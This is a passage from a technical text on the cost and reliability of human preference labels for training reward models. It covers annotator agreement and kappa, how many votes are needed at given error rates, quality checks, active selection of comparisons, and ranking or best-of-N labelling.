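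The team can find the cause by giving the same 38 items to two new groups of non-experts. The first group gets clearer instructions, and the second gets those instructions plus unlimited time and the tools to run the code. Any errors the second group still makes are probably due to a lack of knowledge. If the clearer instructions alone fix half the errors, the team doesn't need to pay specialists to avoid those.

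Routing then has to use something visible before anyone labels the item, such as its topic or whether it contains code that handles passwords. Letting non-experts skip items they feel unsure about helps, but it isn't enough. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model led people to accept more wrong answers about the passages with complete confidence. Items that cross two fields, such as an agent's trajectory that includes both a contract and a spreadsheet, may need a separate judgement from each kind of specialist. Somebody who knows the designer's priorities then has to decide how much each part counts.

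Suppose a quarter of 10,000 comparisons need a specialist, and a specialist's judgement costs five times as much as a non-expert's. Sending only those comparisons to specialists costs the equivalent of 20,000 non-expert judgements, while sending all of them would cost 50,000. Some of the saving can pay for specialists to relabel a random sample of a few hundred items that went to non-experts. They should repeat this after each round of training, because a model that has learned to satisfy non-experts will produce errors that didn't appear in the pilot.

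## Measuring reliability and paying for repeated labels

Even qualified annotators disagree on some comparisons. Unreliable labels carry less information, so a project has to buy more of them. A team can find out how many more by having two or more people judge some of the same items and measuring how often their answers match.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers.

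| | Ben prefers A | Ben prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann prefers A | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Ann prefers B | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They chose the same answer for 42 + 32 = 74 pairs, so their percent agreement is 74%. Part of that is luck. If Ann picked A 60% of the time and Ben picked it 50% of the time, both without reading anything, they would both pick A for about 30 pairs and both pick B for about 20. Guessing alone would give 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 50 points they achieved:

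κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When annotators compare two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. Kappa is more useful when one label is much more common than the other. If two people each label a random 95% of an agent's attempts "failure", they will agree on about 90.5% of the attempts, but kappa will be about 0.

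Kappa can also look far too low. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator accepted, was also 99.5%. With almost no bad pairs in the sample, nobody can tell whether the annotators would have noticed one. It is best to report percent agreement, kappa and the table of counts together.

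Neither statistic shows whether the labels are correct. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly. Jha (*Whose Gold?*, 2026) studied MultiPref, a public collection in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of those comparisons, so either one group was wrong or the groups wanted different things.

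### How often annotators agree in practice

When people choose the better of two AI answers, agreement is usually between 60% and 80%. The table includes figures from Anthropic's early chatbot work, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and from three OpenAI studies: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. It also has figures for the GDPval experts and for the students who looked for the causes of agents' failures in LongRCA Bench. The last column gives an approximate kappa, calculated as if all options were equally common.

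| Source | Who judged what | Same answer | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Two researchers, best of four texts | About 60% | 0.47 |
| | Researcher and hired annotator, best of four texts | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two hired annotators, two summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| | Two researchers, two summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
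| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | Researcher and crowdworker, two answers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions* | Two screened annotators | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two annotators who took no screening test | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two experts, professional work | 71% | 0.42 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Two students, step that caused a failure | 40.3% | 0.40 |

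The 63% figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. Anthropic selected the crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, and didn't filter them on agreement. In the InstructGPT study, annotators who took no screening test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who were screened. The screening tested for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and the ability to spot harmful answers, and people can have both and still disagree with one another.

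Agreement also depends on how close the two options are. In the summarisation study, annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, but their labels were no longer independent after the discussion.

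The question experts are asked affects their agreement even more. *MKA* (2026), a set of professional tasks for AI agents, used GDPval's agreement metric but asked experts whether the work met objective criteria, such as a particular computed value or a required field. They agreed 99.8% of the time. Such criteria require almost no interpretation, while GDPval's experts had to compare two pieces of work on all their qualities.

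Agreement in LongRCA Bench is low, but far above chance given that the trajectories average 156 steps. Of the 185 pairs of labels that named different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other. The students agreed on which agent or role was responsible in 66.1% of pairs. The median gap between their chosen steps was zero when they agreed on this and 42 when they didn't. In an earlier practice round on 100 trajectories, they had named the same step in only 24.7% of pairs.

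In the main round, the team collected 302 more labels than it had trajectories. At 35 minutes each, these second opinions took about 176 hours. Two experts then resolved the disagreements, and the team removed 60 of 1,200 trajectories, some because their cause remained ambiguous.

Labels this noisy can still be good enough to rank systems. LongRCA compared six automatic methods for finding the faulty step in trajectories that had several labels, picking one person's label at random for each trajectory. The same method came first in all 10,000 repetitions. Jha likewise found that expert and crowd labels put six chatbots in the same order, but estimated an 86% chance that at least one would change place with ten chatbots. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that it will learn the right preferences.

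### How errors raise the number of labels

Suppose a comparison has a right answer and each annotator gets it wrong with probability η, independently of the others. On average the right answer wins a share 1 − η of the votes, which is ½(1 − 2η) above an even split. With n votes, the share varies by about 1/(2√n) through luck, as in the contests between actions described earlier. The lead equals this variation when

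½(1 − 2η) = 1/(2√n), so n = 1/(1 − 2η)²

If annotators never err, one vote is enough. The number of votes needed, n, rises to about 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 4 at 25%, and 11 at 35%. At these error rates, n votes give the correct answer an expected lead only equal to the usual variation, so the majority can still be wrong. An expected lead of twice the usual variation takes four times as many votes.

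If three annotators each have an error rate of 25%, all three are wrong 0.25³ = 1.56% of the time, and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 = 14.06% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong 15.6% of the time. Compared with using a single annotator, this triples the cost but removes only a little over a third of the errors.

| Error rate of one vote | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Error left after 3 votes | Error left after 5 votes | Votes needed for less than 5% error |
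|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 25% | 4 | 15.6% | 10.4% | 9 |
| 35% | 11 | 28.2% | 23.5% | 29 |

A team rarely knows the error rate, but can estimate it from agreement if it assumes that all annotators are equally reliable. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a equals (1 − η)² + η². This rearranges to

(1 − 2η)² = 2a − 1

The right-hand side is the kappa of a balanced two-way comparison, so the number of votes needed grows as 1/κ. Agreement of 72% implies an error rate of about 17% and multiplies the number of votes by 2.3.

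For Anthropic's 63%, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 25% and a multiplier of almost 4. But if the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate was 37% and the multiplier is about 15. The agreement figure can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

In the summarisation study, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%. The researchers made errors too, which limited how high agreement could go. If everyone's error rate was 17%, even perfect labels would match the researchers' only 83% of the time, and the majority of three independent votes should match about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%.

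### Where voting fails

If 60% of potential annotators share a misconception about a comparison, a single vote is wrong 60% of the time. The majority is wrong 65% of the time with three votes, 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. Buying more votes therefore makes the team more certain of the wrong answer. The formula doesn't reveal this problem, because squaring removes the direction of the error, so it gives 25 votes for error rates of both 40% and 60%.

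*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the 2026 study of the pronoun "they", has an example of a shared error, although its labels were not preferences. The instructions told annotators to count "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many applied a different rule, that statements about all members of a group are generic. Asking more annotators would have confirmed that rule. The paper treats this as a fault in the instructions and revises the categories, so the disagreement was worth examining before settling it by majority vote.

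A majority vote of the students and self-described experts was right on 86.2% of all the items. Individually, they averaged about 70% accuracy. With roughly a dozen votes per item, the majority should have been right more than 90% of the time if individual errors had been independent.

Voting also helps less when errors are concentrated on hard items. Suppose annotators are wrong 5% of the time on half the comparisons and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average error rate of 25%. A majority vote of three annotators would be wrong 21.6% of the time, compared with 15.6% if the error rate were 25% on every comparison. Nearly all the remaining errors are on the hard half, where the team would need a better-informed annotator or a clearer question.

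### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

If errors are random and new comparisons are cheap, buying labels for new comparisons is usually better than buying repeated labels. At an error rate of 25%, one label has (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25 as much information as a perfect label, so labels on three new comparisons have 0.75 in total. A majority vote of three labels on the same comparison has a 15.6% error rate, which gives (1 − 2 × 0.156)² = 0.47. The new comparisons therefore provide about 60% more information for the same number of labels. At an error rate of 10%, they provide more than twice as much.

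The summarisation team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Khetan and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when annotators' quality is above a threshold. Their algorithm can estimate each annotator's quality without repeated labels by checking how often the annotator disagrees with the model it is training.

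Repeated labels can be the better purchase when each comparison is expensive to produce. If preparing a comparison costs c times as much as one judgement, then a comparison with one label costs 1 + c judgements, and one with three labels costs 3 + c. Using the information figures above, three labels are the better purchase if c is greater than about 1.25 at an error rate of 25%, or about 4 at an error rate of 10%. Two chatbot answers cost almost nothing to generate, so a language-model project should normally buy new comparisons. A physical robot may need ten minutes of supervision to produce a clip that someone can judge in four seconds, so it makes sense to have several people judge each clip.

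Repeated labels are also easier to justify in a test set, but the right number depends on what the test measures. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers is to collect one label each on as many items as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. That comparison treats variation among people's responses as part of what it measures, whereas the classifier comparison assumes one correct label per item.

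A team that takes the majority of three votes can save money by paying for the third only when the first two annotators disagree, because otherwise it can't change the result. At an error rate of 25%, the first two disagree on 37.5% of items, so this takes an average of 2.375 judgements per item instead of 3. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more flexible version, which labels every item once and then repeatedly requests another label for whichever item is most uncertain. For very large collections, it suggests stopping work on each item at a chosen confidence or a maximum number of labels, so that a few difficult items don't use up the budget.

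*Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method that predicts which annotators are likely to be outvoted on an item and cancels those assignments. This can cut the cost by 35% while keeping more than 99.9% of the majority labels. But the method preserves the majority's answer even when it is wrong, and it removes disagreement that might have revealed a problem.

Collecting more labels does not make up for a poor source. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their small initial set, the reward model barely improved, whereas adding checked pairs improved it steadily. A pilot can test whether to label more examples once or fewer examples repeatedly by copying the design of *Clean or Annotate* (2021), which trained one model on 12,000 examples labelled once and another on 4,000 labelled three times, then compared them on separate data.

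### Errors and real differences in preference

All these calculations assume that each comparison has a right answer, but often it doesn't. If one annotator wants a short reply and another wants the details, they can choose differently and both be correct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" if it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and "signal" if it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. Training annotators can reduce the noise, but it can't remove differences in what they want, only teach them to apply somebody else's preference.

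Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and another collection, HelpSteer2. After leaving out cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these that they read, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, ambiguous requests in about a fifth of each, and errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24% respectively. A disagreement could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately about them, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

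Majority voting discards these differences. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a reward model trained on individual labels should learn a gap of about 0.41, as in the earlier example of the medical answers. If nine people vote on each such comparison and the team keeps only the winner, A wins 73% of the time and the gap becomes 1.01, so the reward model learns a mild preference as a strong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models predicted similarly decisive winners whether annotators agreed or disagreed. Training on all the individual labels didn't solve the problem, but models that predicted a range of rewards for each answer were better at detecting disagreement.

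Robot data has the same problem, since one annotator may value smooth movement and another speed. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrefMoE* that a single reward model averages these incompatible criteria. They trained a reward model that combines four scoring components, using weights it computes for each trajectory. It had the best average result in each of three groups of simulated tasks, though not in every task. Such a model still produces one final reward, so the project has to decide whose preferences that reward should represent.

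Asking annotators for their reasons helps to separate differences in judgment from mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined hate-speech data in which annotators had highlighted the words that led them to choose a label. It found that people who chose different labels had mostly highlighted overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had evidently read the post but set different thresholds for what counts as hateful.

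Annotators sometimes disagree because one question combines two. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference instead, agreement was 61.65%. Answering two questions takes longer than answering one, but the annotator still reads the answers only once.

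Some labels don't reflect any settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% concerned content that gave no basis for an opinion, and that in another 32% the person seemed to have formed a judgement on the spot. They recommend leaving out or downweighting the first kind and treating the second as weak evidence.

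### Paying for discarded labels

Projects also pay for labels they don't use. If a team keeps a share s of its labels, the price of a usable label is the original price divided by s. The pronoun study discarded the work of 23 of its 41 self-described experts from a crowdsourcing site, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75. These labels weren't preferences, so preference labels may cost a different amount.

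The comparison with the students is also less clear than it seems, because their $68.75 doesn't account for discarded work. The study excluded people who did worse than chance on its attention checks, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Only two of the seven students remained, and counting only their work would raise the students' price to about $240. With no work discarded, the crowdworkers were cheaper even per correct label, at $59.82 per 100 compared with $85.13 for the students.

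Preference data can have much lower losses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) removed 151 of 972 preference judgements (15.5%) because they were incomplete, failed an attention check or showed other abnormal behaviour. This raises the price of each remaining label by about 18%.

Discarding more labels doesn't necessarily improve the reward model. In the summarisation study, leaving out annotators who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. Filtering can also change the preferences that remain. In a collection of ratings of harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing those annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A team should compare the labels before and after filtering rather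 than assume that the removed ones were random errors.

### Checks to run during collection

*Gold items* are comparisons with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary ones. If each annotator receives 20 and the team investigates anyone who gets five or more wrong, it will flag about 4% of annotators with a 10% error rate and about 88% of those with a 35% error rate. Gold items should look like ordinary work. The pronoun study hid four in each set of 48 by choosing posts that made sense only if the annotator opened the surrounding discussion. If the known answer is a matter of taste, annotators with different tastes will be marked wrong.

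Gold items can also affect pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) assumes annotators choose how much effort to make, and uses gold items to monitor that effort and reward careful work.

*Repeated items* show how consistent each annotator is. In Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, ten people judged some comparisons again after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). By the formula above, 68% implies a random error rate of 20%, but with only 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be from 16 to 25%.

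Self-agreement also helps to explain disagreement between annotators. If annotators differ only through random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as they agree with their own earlier answers. If self-agreement is 85% and agreement between annotators is 65%, most of the gap comes from stable differences in taste, knowledge or interpretation, and the team should read the disagreements before buying more votes. When annotators see a comparison for the second time, the order of the answers should be swapped, and enough time should have passed for them to forget the first showing.

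Gold and repeated items don't work when a chatbot's own users supply the labels, because the company doesn't control what they ask. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, someone who clicks at random will choose it only 50% of the time. The method needs many comparisons per user, and it can misclassify users with unusual taste as careless.

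The summarisation team used a similar check on hired annotators. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from an early model and human-written ones, and the team tracked how often the annotators preferred each. A change would have shown that the annotators' standards were shifting.

*Response times* are almost free to collect. Two 150-word answers take about 75 seconds to read, so a series of ten-second judgements is worth investigating. Checking whether an annotator's times rise with the length of the answers also helps, since someone who spends 20 seconds on every pair probably isn't reading the long ones. Times alone are a poor reason to reject work, because some pairs have an obvious winner and a skilled annotator may be fast.

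*Audits* catch errors that the other checks miss, including misconceptions that annotators share. Someone who knows the subject and the designer's priorities relabels a random sample without seeing the original labels. If 15% of 200 audited labels differ, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious decline between batches. The auditor should then discuss the differences with the annotators, as the summarisation team did through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls.

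For a collection of 10,000 comparisons, 500 gold items, 500 repeats and 300 audits add 13% to the number of judgements. The team should store every individual label with an anonymous annotator number and the time it took. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in four public collections but couldn't use two of them. In one, no two people had seen the same item, and the other was published with only combined scores.

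## Learning more from each human label

A project can choose which comparisons to show, reuse material it already has, or ask annotators for more than a choice between two options. Researchers report that these methods cut the number of labels needed by a factor of four to twenty. They usually measured the reduction with a program in place of the annotator, and a program answers a hard comparison as quickly and reliably as an easy one.

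### Choosing the next comparison

Many comparisons teach a partly trained reward model very little, because it already predicts which option the annotator will prefer. *Active selection* chooses comparisons that the model can't predict. The usual method is to train several reward models on the same labels, each from different random starting weights, and use this *ensemble* to predict preferences for many unlabelled pairs. Annotators then label the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

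Suppose three reward models give these probabilities that an annotator will prefer the first clip of each pair:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Standard deviation | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 88% | 98% | 4 points | 0.02 bits |
| B | 52.5% | 50% | 47.5% | 2 points | 0.001 bits |
| C | 88% | 50% | 12% | 31 points | 0.32 bits |

The models all predict that the annotator will prefer the first clip in pair A and is about equally likely to prefer either clip in pair B. Their predictions conflict only on pair C, so the program sends C to the annotator. If the annotator prefers the first clip, the training penalty is 0.13 for model 1, 0.69 for model 2 and 2.13 for model 3. Model 3 therefore changes the most.

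The last column shows a related measure, *information gain*, which is the uncertainty in the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty in their separate predictions. For pair C, the average prediction is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. The separate predictions have 0.53, 1 and 0.53 bits, or 0.68 on average, so the gain is 0.32 bits. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried several selection measures with five kinds of reward model. Only information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five.

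The evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement is mixed. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that it worsened performance on some tasks. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allowed only ten comparisons per task, drawn from a fixed collection of recorded robot trajectories. Across the seven tasks in its test of selection methods, the average score was 58 with random pairs and 57 with pairs chosen by disagreement.

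Their own method raised the average to 83. It trains a separate estimate of long-term reward from each reward model, then looks for the two trajectories whose difference in long-term value the estimates disagree about most. This avoids using labels on details of the reward that don't affect which policy is best.

Such results may still overstate the value of ten labels, because an agent that learns from recorded trajectories can do well by staying close to them. On a task called push, Yang and colleagues' method scored 59.1 with ten labels, while a reward of zero everywhere gave 57.5. On a soccer task, their method scored 45.4, and reversing the sign of the true reward gave 44.0. The labels clearly helped on a sweeping task, raising the score from 29.0 with zero reward to 78.5. Tests on recorded data should therefore include a run with no labels.

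### Batches, faster updates and easier pairs

Choosing one comparison at a time keeps annotators waiting while the computer updates its models and searches for the next pair. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that participants in an earlier robot study complained about the speed. Choosing a batch of comparisons reduces the waiting and lets several people work at the same time. But the 20 highest-scoring pairs may be nearly alike, so the second answer would add little to the first.

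Biyik and colleagues therefore choose batches that are both varied and informative, using a determinantal point process, which makes similar items unlikely to be selected together. For two equally informative pairs with similarity s, the chance of selecting both is proportional to 1 − s². This is 0.99 when s is 0.1, 0.19 when s is 0.9, and zero when the pairs are identical. Larger batches reduce waiting but usually need more labels in total, because each comparison is chosen without knowing the answers to the others in the batch.

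Zhou and Biyik reduce the waiting in another way. Retraining five networks after every answer is slow, and describing the uncertainty in one network directly takes too much memory. A network with 5,000 weights would need a table of 25 million numbers to record how errors in the weights vary together. Their method allows the weights to vary in only 200 directions, so the table has 40,000 numbers. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, revises the table using only the new label. The program can then draw 100 slightly different reward models from the table and calculate the information gain.

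With 60 comparisons per task, this method took about a fifth of the time of a five-network ensemble. It predicted preferences at least as well as the other methods, but agents trained on the resulting rewards performed about the same regardless of which active method was used. The method therefore mainly saves computation and waiting time. The main tests used synthetic labels, and none of the methods fit crowdsourced labels well. The researchers attribute this to differences in taste that a single reward function can't represent.

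Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, try to pick pairs of clips that people can easily tell apart. Their program uses the path of the robot's gripper in each clip to find the 30% of pairs with the most movement, then chooses those in which the two grippers move in the most different directions. The method also encourages the robot to explore places that appear often in the labelled clips but that it has rarely visited.

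On a task where the robot turns a door lock, SENIOR succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Over six tasks, its best version averaged 97% success, compared with 70% for the best competitor. The selection rule and the exploration both contributed to the fourfold reduction in labels. A program with access to the true reward gave all the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people find the chosen pairs easier to compare. The selection rule could also fail on tasks where the robot should hold still.

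### Reusing experience and earlier tasks

An agent stores the steps it has taken along with the reward predicted for each one. Those predictions go out of date whenever new labels change the reward model. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced the practice of recalculating the reward of every stored step after each update. If the agent has taken 200,000 steps when the next 20 labels arrive, it can train on all 200,000 with rewards that reflect the new labels. The recalculation takes some computing but no human time.

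PEBBLE also has the agent explore before anyone labels anything, so that the first comparisons show varied behaviour instead of random movements. This helps with walking robots, but *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) found that it helped much less with robot arms, which have to reach and handle an object before there is much useful behaviour to compare. Even with both techniques, PEBBLE used up to 50,000 synthetic labels on some arm tasks. A person taking 4 seconds per label would need about 56 hours to provide that many.

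Hejna and Sadigh cut the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of 20 by training the reward model on related tasks first. Their method looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on a small set of labels will produce a good reward model. For each earlier task, it takes a trial training step, measures the remaining error, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error. On a new task, the reward model starts from these weights. Whenever more labels come in, it returns to the same starting weights and trains again on all the new task's labels, which worked better than continuing from its latest weights.

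On six new tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method nearly always succeeded with between 200 and 2,500 labels. But it also needed 1.5 million synthetic labels from ten earlier tasks, with 25 variations per task and 6,000 comparisons per variation. People would have taken about 1,700 hours to produce that many labels at 4 seconds each. The method therefore saves money only if the earlier tasks already have reward formulas or labels.

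The trials with people were small. One expert, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, trained agents on four simulated tasks with 36 to 100 labels per agent. The agent with the pretrained reward model learned to close a window from 64 labels, while PEBBLE failed completely. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door, perhaps because slamming the arm into the door is enough. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, gave feedback on a task in which an arm reaches for a hidden target. Pretraining helped all four users, but performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward.

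The expert trained four agents at once, which took between 22 minutes and an hour per task. That works out to roughly 9 to 11 seconds per comparison, including some time spent waiting for the agents to train. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds.

The researchers also tested the method on a physical Franka Panda arm, using policies trained in simulation. The arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on the two reaching tasks, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When it pushed a block, the block ended up 19 cm and 6 cm from its two targets, compared with 28 cm and 17 cm for PEBBLE. None of these averages met the researchers' thresholds for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The paper marks the runs that used human labels, and the robot-arm runs aren't marked. The result is evidence that a learned reward can transfer to a real robot, but it doesn't show that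 a person could train such a reward with a few dozen answers.

### Rankings and best-of-N choices

Annotators can also give more than one bit per answer. The extra information is worth collecting if it reduces the number of judgements needed by a larger factor than it increases the time each one takes.

Ranking several text answers at once yields more information per minute of reading than comparing separate pairs, because annotators read each answer only once. Reading four 150-word answers takes 2.5 minutes, and ranking them gives a preference for all six pairs. Six separate comparisons of new answers would require reading twelve answers, which takes 7.5 minutes. The six preferences from a ranking aren't independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, while six separate labels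 carry up to 6. Per minute of reading, the ranking's maximum is still about 2.3 times as high.

Annotators in the InstructGPT study ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model overfitted when the researchers mixed pairs from different rankings as if each pair were an independent label, so they had to keep all the pairs from one ranking together during training.

Ranking saves more reading time than deciding time. Sorting nine answers can take 19 pairwise decisions, and the middle places are often hard to decide. Yang and colleagues mention LiRE, a 2024 method that builds a ranked list of trajectories through a series of comparisons. If each comparison halves the remaining list, placing a new trajectory in a ranked list of 15 takes four comparisons and gives its order relative to all 15.

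Picking only the best answer avoids the work of ranking the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a method that generates N answers, takes the best one, and pairs it with one of the others. In the paper's experiment on chatbot answers, 2,048 labels with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary comparisons.

The method works because the best of 16 answers is usually much better than the answer it is paired with. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the reward gap that the model learns between two answers grows roughly as

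N × ln(F₁/F₂)

where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of all answers that each one equals or beats. For answers at the 90th and 60th percentiles, this is 0.8 when N is 2 and 6.5 when N is 16. A wider gap is easier to learn from a few labels. But a large N also means that annotators' choices seldom compare two middling answers with each other. With 131,072 labels in a simulated task, ordinary pairs gave up to 10 points more accuracy than best-of-eight choices.

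A reward model made the choices in the chatbot experiment, so the fourfold reduction is in labels, not human effort. A person who picked the best of 16 answers by knockout tournament would need 15 comparisons, because every answer except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a tournament takes about log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 choices would take 30,720 pairwise decisions, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary comparisons. People would also have to read twice as many answers, which would take about 341 hours instead of 171 at 150 words per answer. Best-of-N choices make more sense for images, because people can take in several at a glance.

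The researchers also found that, for a safety task, adding more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it considerably. A project can change the mixture of answers without giving annotators more work.

### Labels on steps and explanations

Labels on individual steps can reveal faulty reasoning behind a correct result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers at OpenAI had people mark the steps of a language model's mathematical solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. The language model solved 78.2% of a set of test problems when a reward model trained on these labels was used to choose among many candidate solutions, compared with 72.4% when the reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct.

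A program could check final answers at almost no cost, so the added benefit of the human labels was about six percentage points. Human labels are more worth paying for where no program can check the result, or where a correct answer reached by bad reasoning would be dangerous. The team also had annotators concentrate on convincing solutions with wrong answers. It estimated that this made each label 2.6 times as useful, but it measured the gain using labels from a larger reward model rather than from people.

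Mathematical solutions are well suited to step labels because they are short and an annotator has to follow every step anyway. For AI agents, finding the decisive error appears to take nearly twice as long as judging whether the agent succeeded. Locating one error among 100 steps could provide up to 6.6 bits of information, but annotators disagree about the location so often, as in LongRCA Bench, that much of the extra detail is unreliable.

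Explanations are a form of step label that takes less work. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) proposes that annotators choose the better of two clips and then mark the moments that decided it. The computer finds the moments that most affect the reward model's output and adds a training penalty when they differ from the marked ones. If someone prefers a walking robot because it recovered from a stumble, the reward model learns to base its output on the stumble rather than the 40 ordinary steps around it.

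In tests with 700 comparisons each, the average score was higher with explanations on all three simulated robots. The improvement was clear only for the Hopper, and the agents trained without explanations eventually caught up. A program supplied the explanations by analysing an agent that could already do the task, so the tests did not measure how long people take to mark the moments or how well they do it. Karalus accepts that marking requires more mental effort. If it doubles the time per comparison from 4 to 8 seconds, explanations have to more than halve the number of comparisons to save any time.

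### Interfaces that point out differences

Annotators may also give better answers if the labeling interface helps them notice what matters. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), twelve people compared videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins and described how they decided. Some overlooked details or changed their criteria partway through. One participant at first considered knocking a can over a serious failure, then saw that the robot could still pick it up.

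The researchers built an interface that highlights unusual features of each trajectory, such as a collision or a long path, and lets annotators jump to the relevant moment in the video. It also shows varied trajectories early, so annotators can settle on their criteria, and suggests a break when they become inconsistent. The researchers had 42 people label 115 pairs each, including ten repeats, half with this interface and half with a plain one.

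People who used the new interface gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for people who used the plain one. They also took 1,877 seconds on average instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. If the inconsistencies are random errors, the formula that relates agreement to information gives 2 × 0.79 − 1 = 0.58 for the plain interface and 0.78 for the new one. Each label from the new interface therefore carries about 34% more information but takes 39% longer, so the information per hour is almost unchanged.

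That makes the interface a poor way to save time on simulated clips, which are easy to produce. It is more attractive when each trajectory comes from a physical robot, because better labels mean the project needs fewer trajectories. However, highlighting collisions may make people care about them more than they otherwise would.

### Simulated annotators and people

FARPLS is unusual in having been tested mainly on people.

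| Method | Reported result | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-based selection and exploration (Ni and colleagues) | At least 4 times fewer labels | Program with the true reward |
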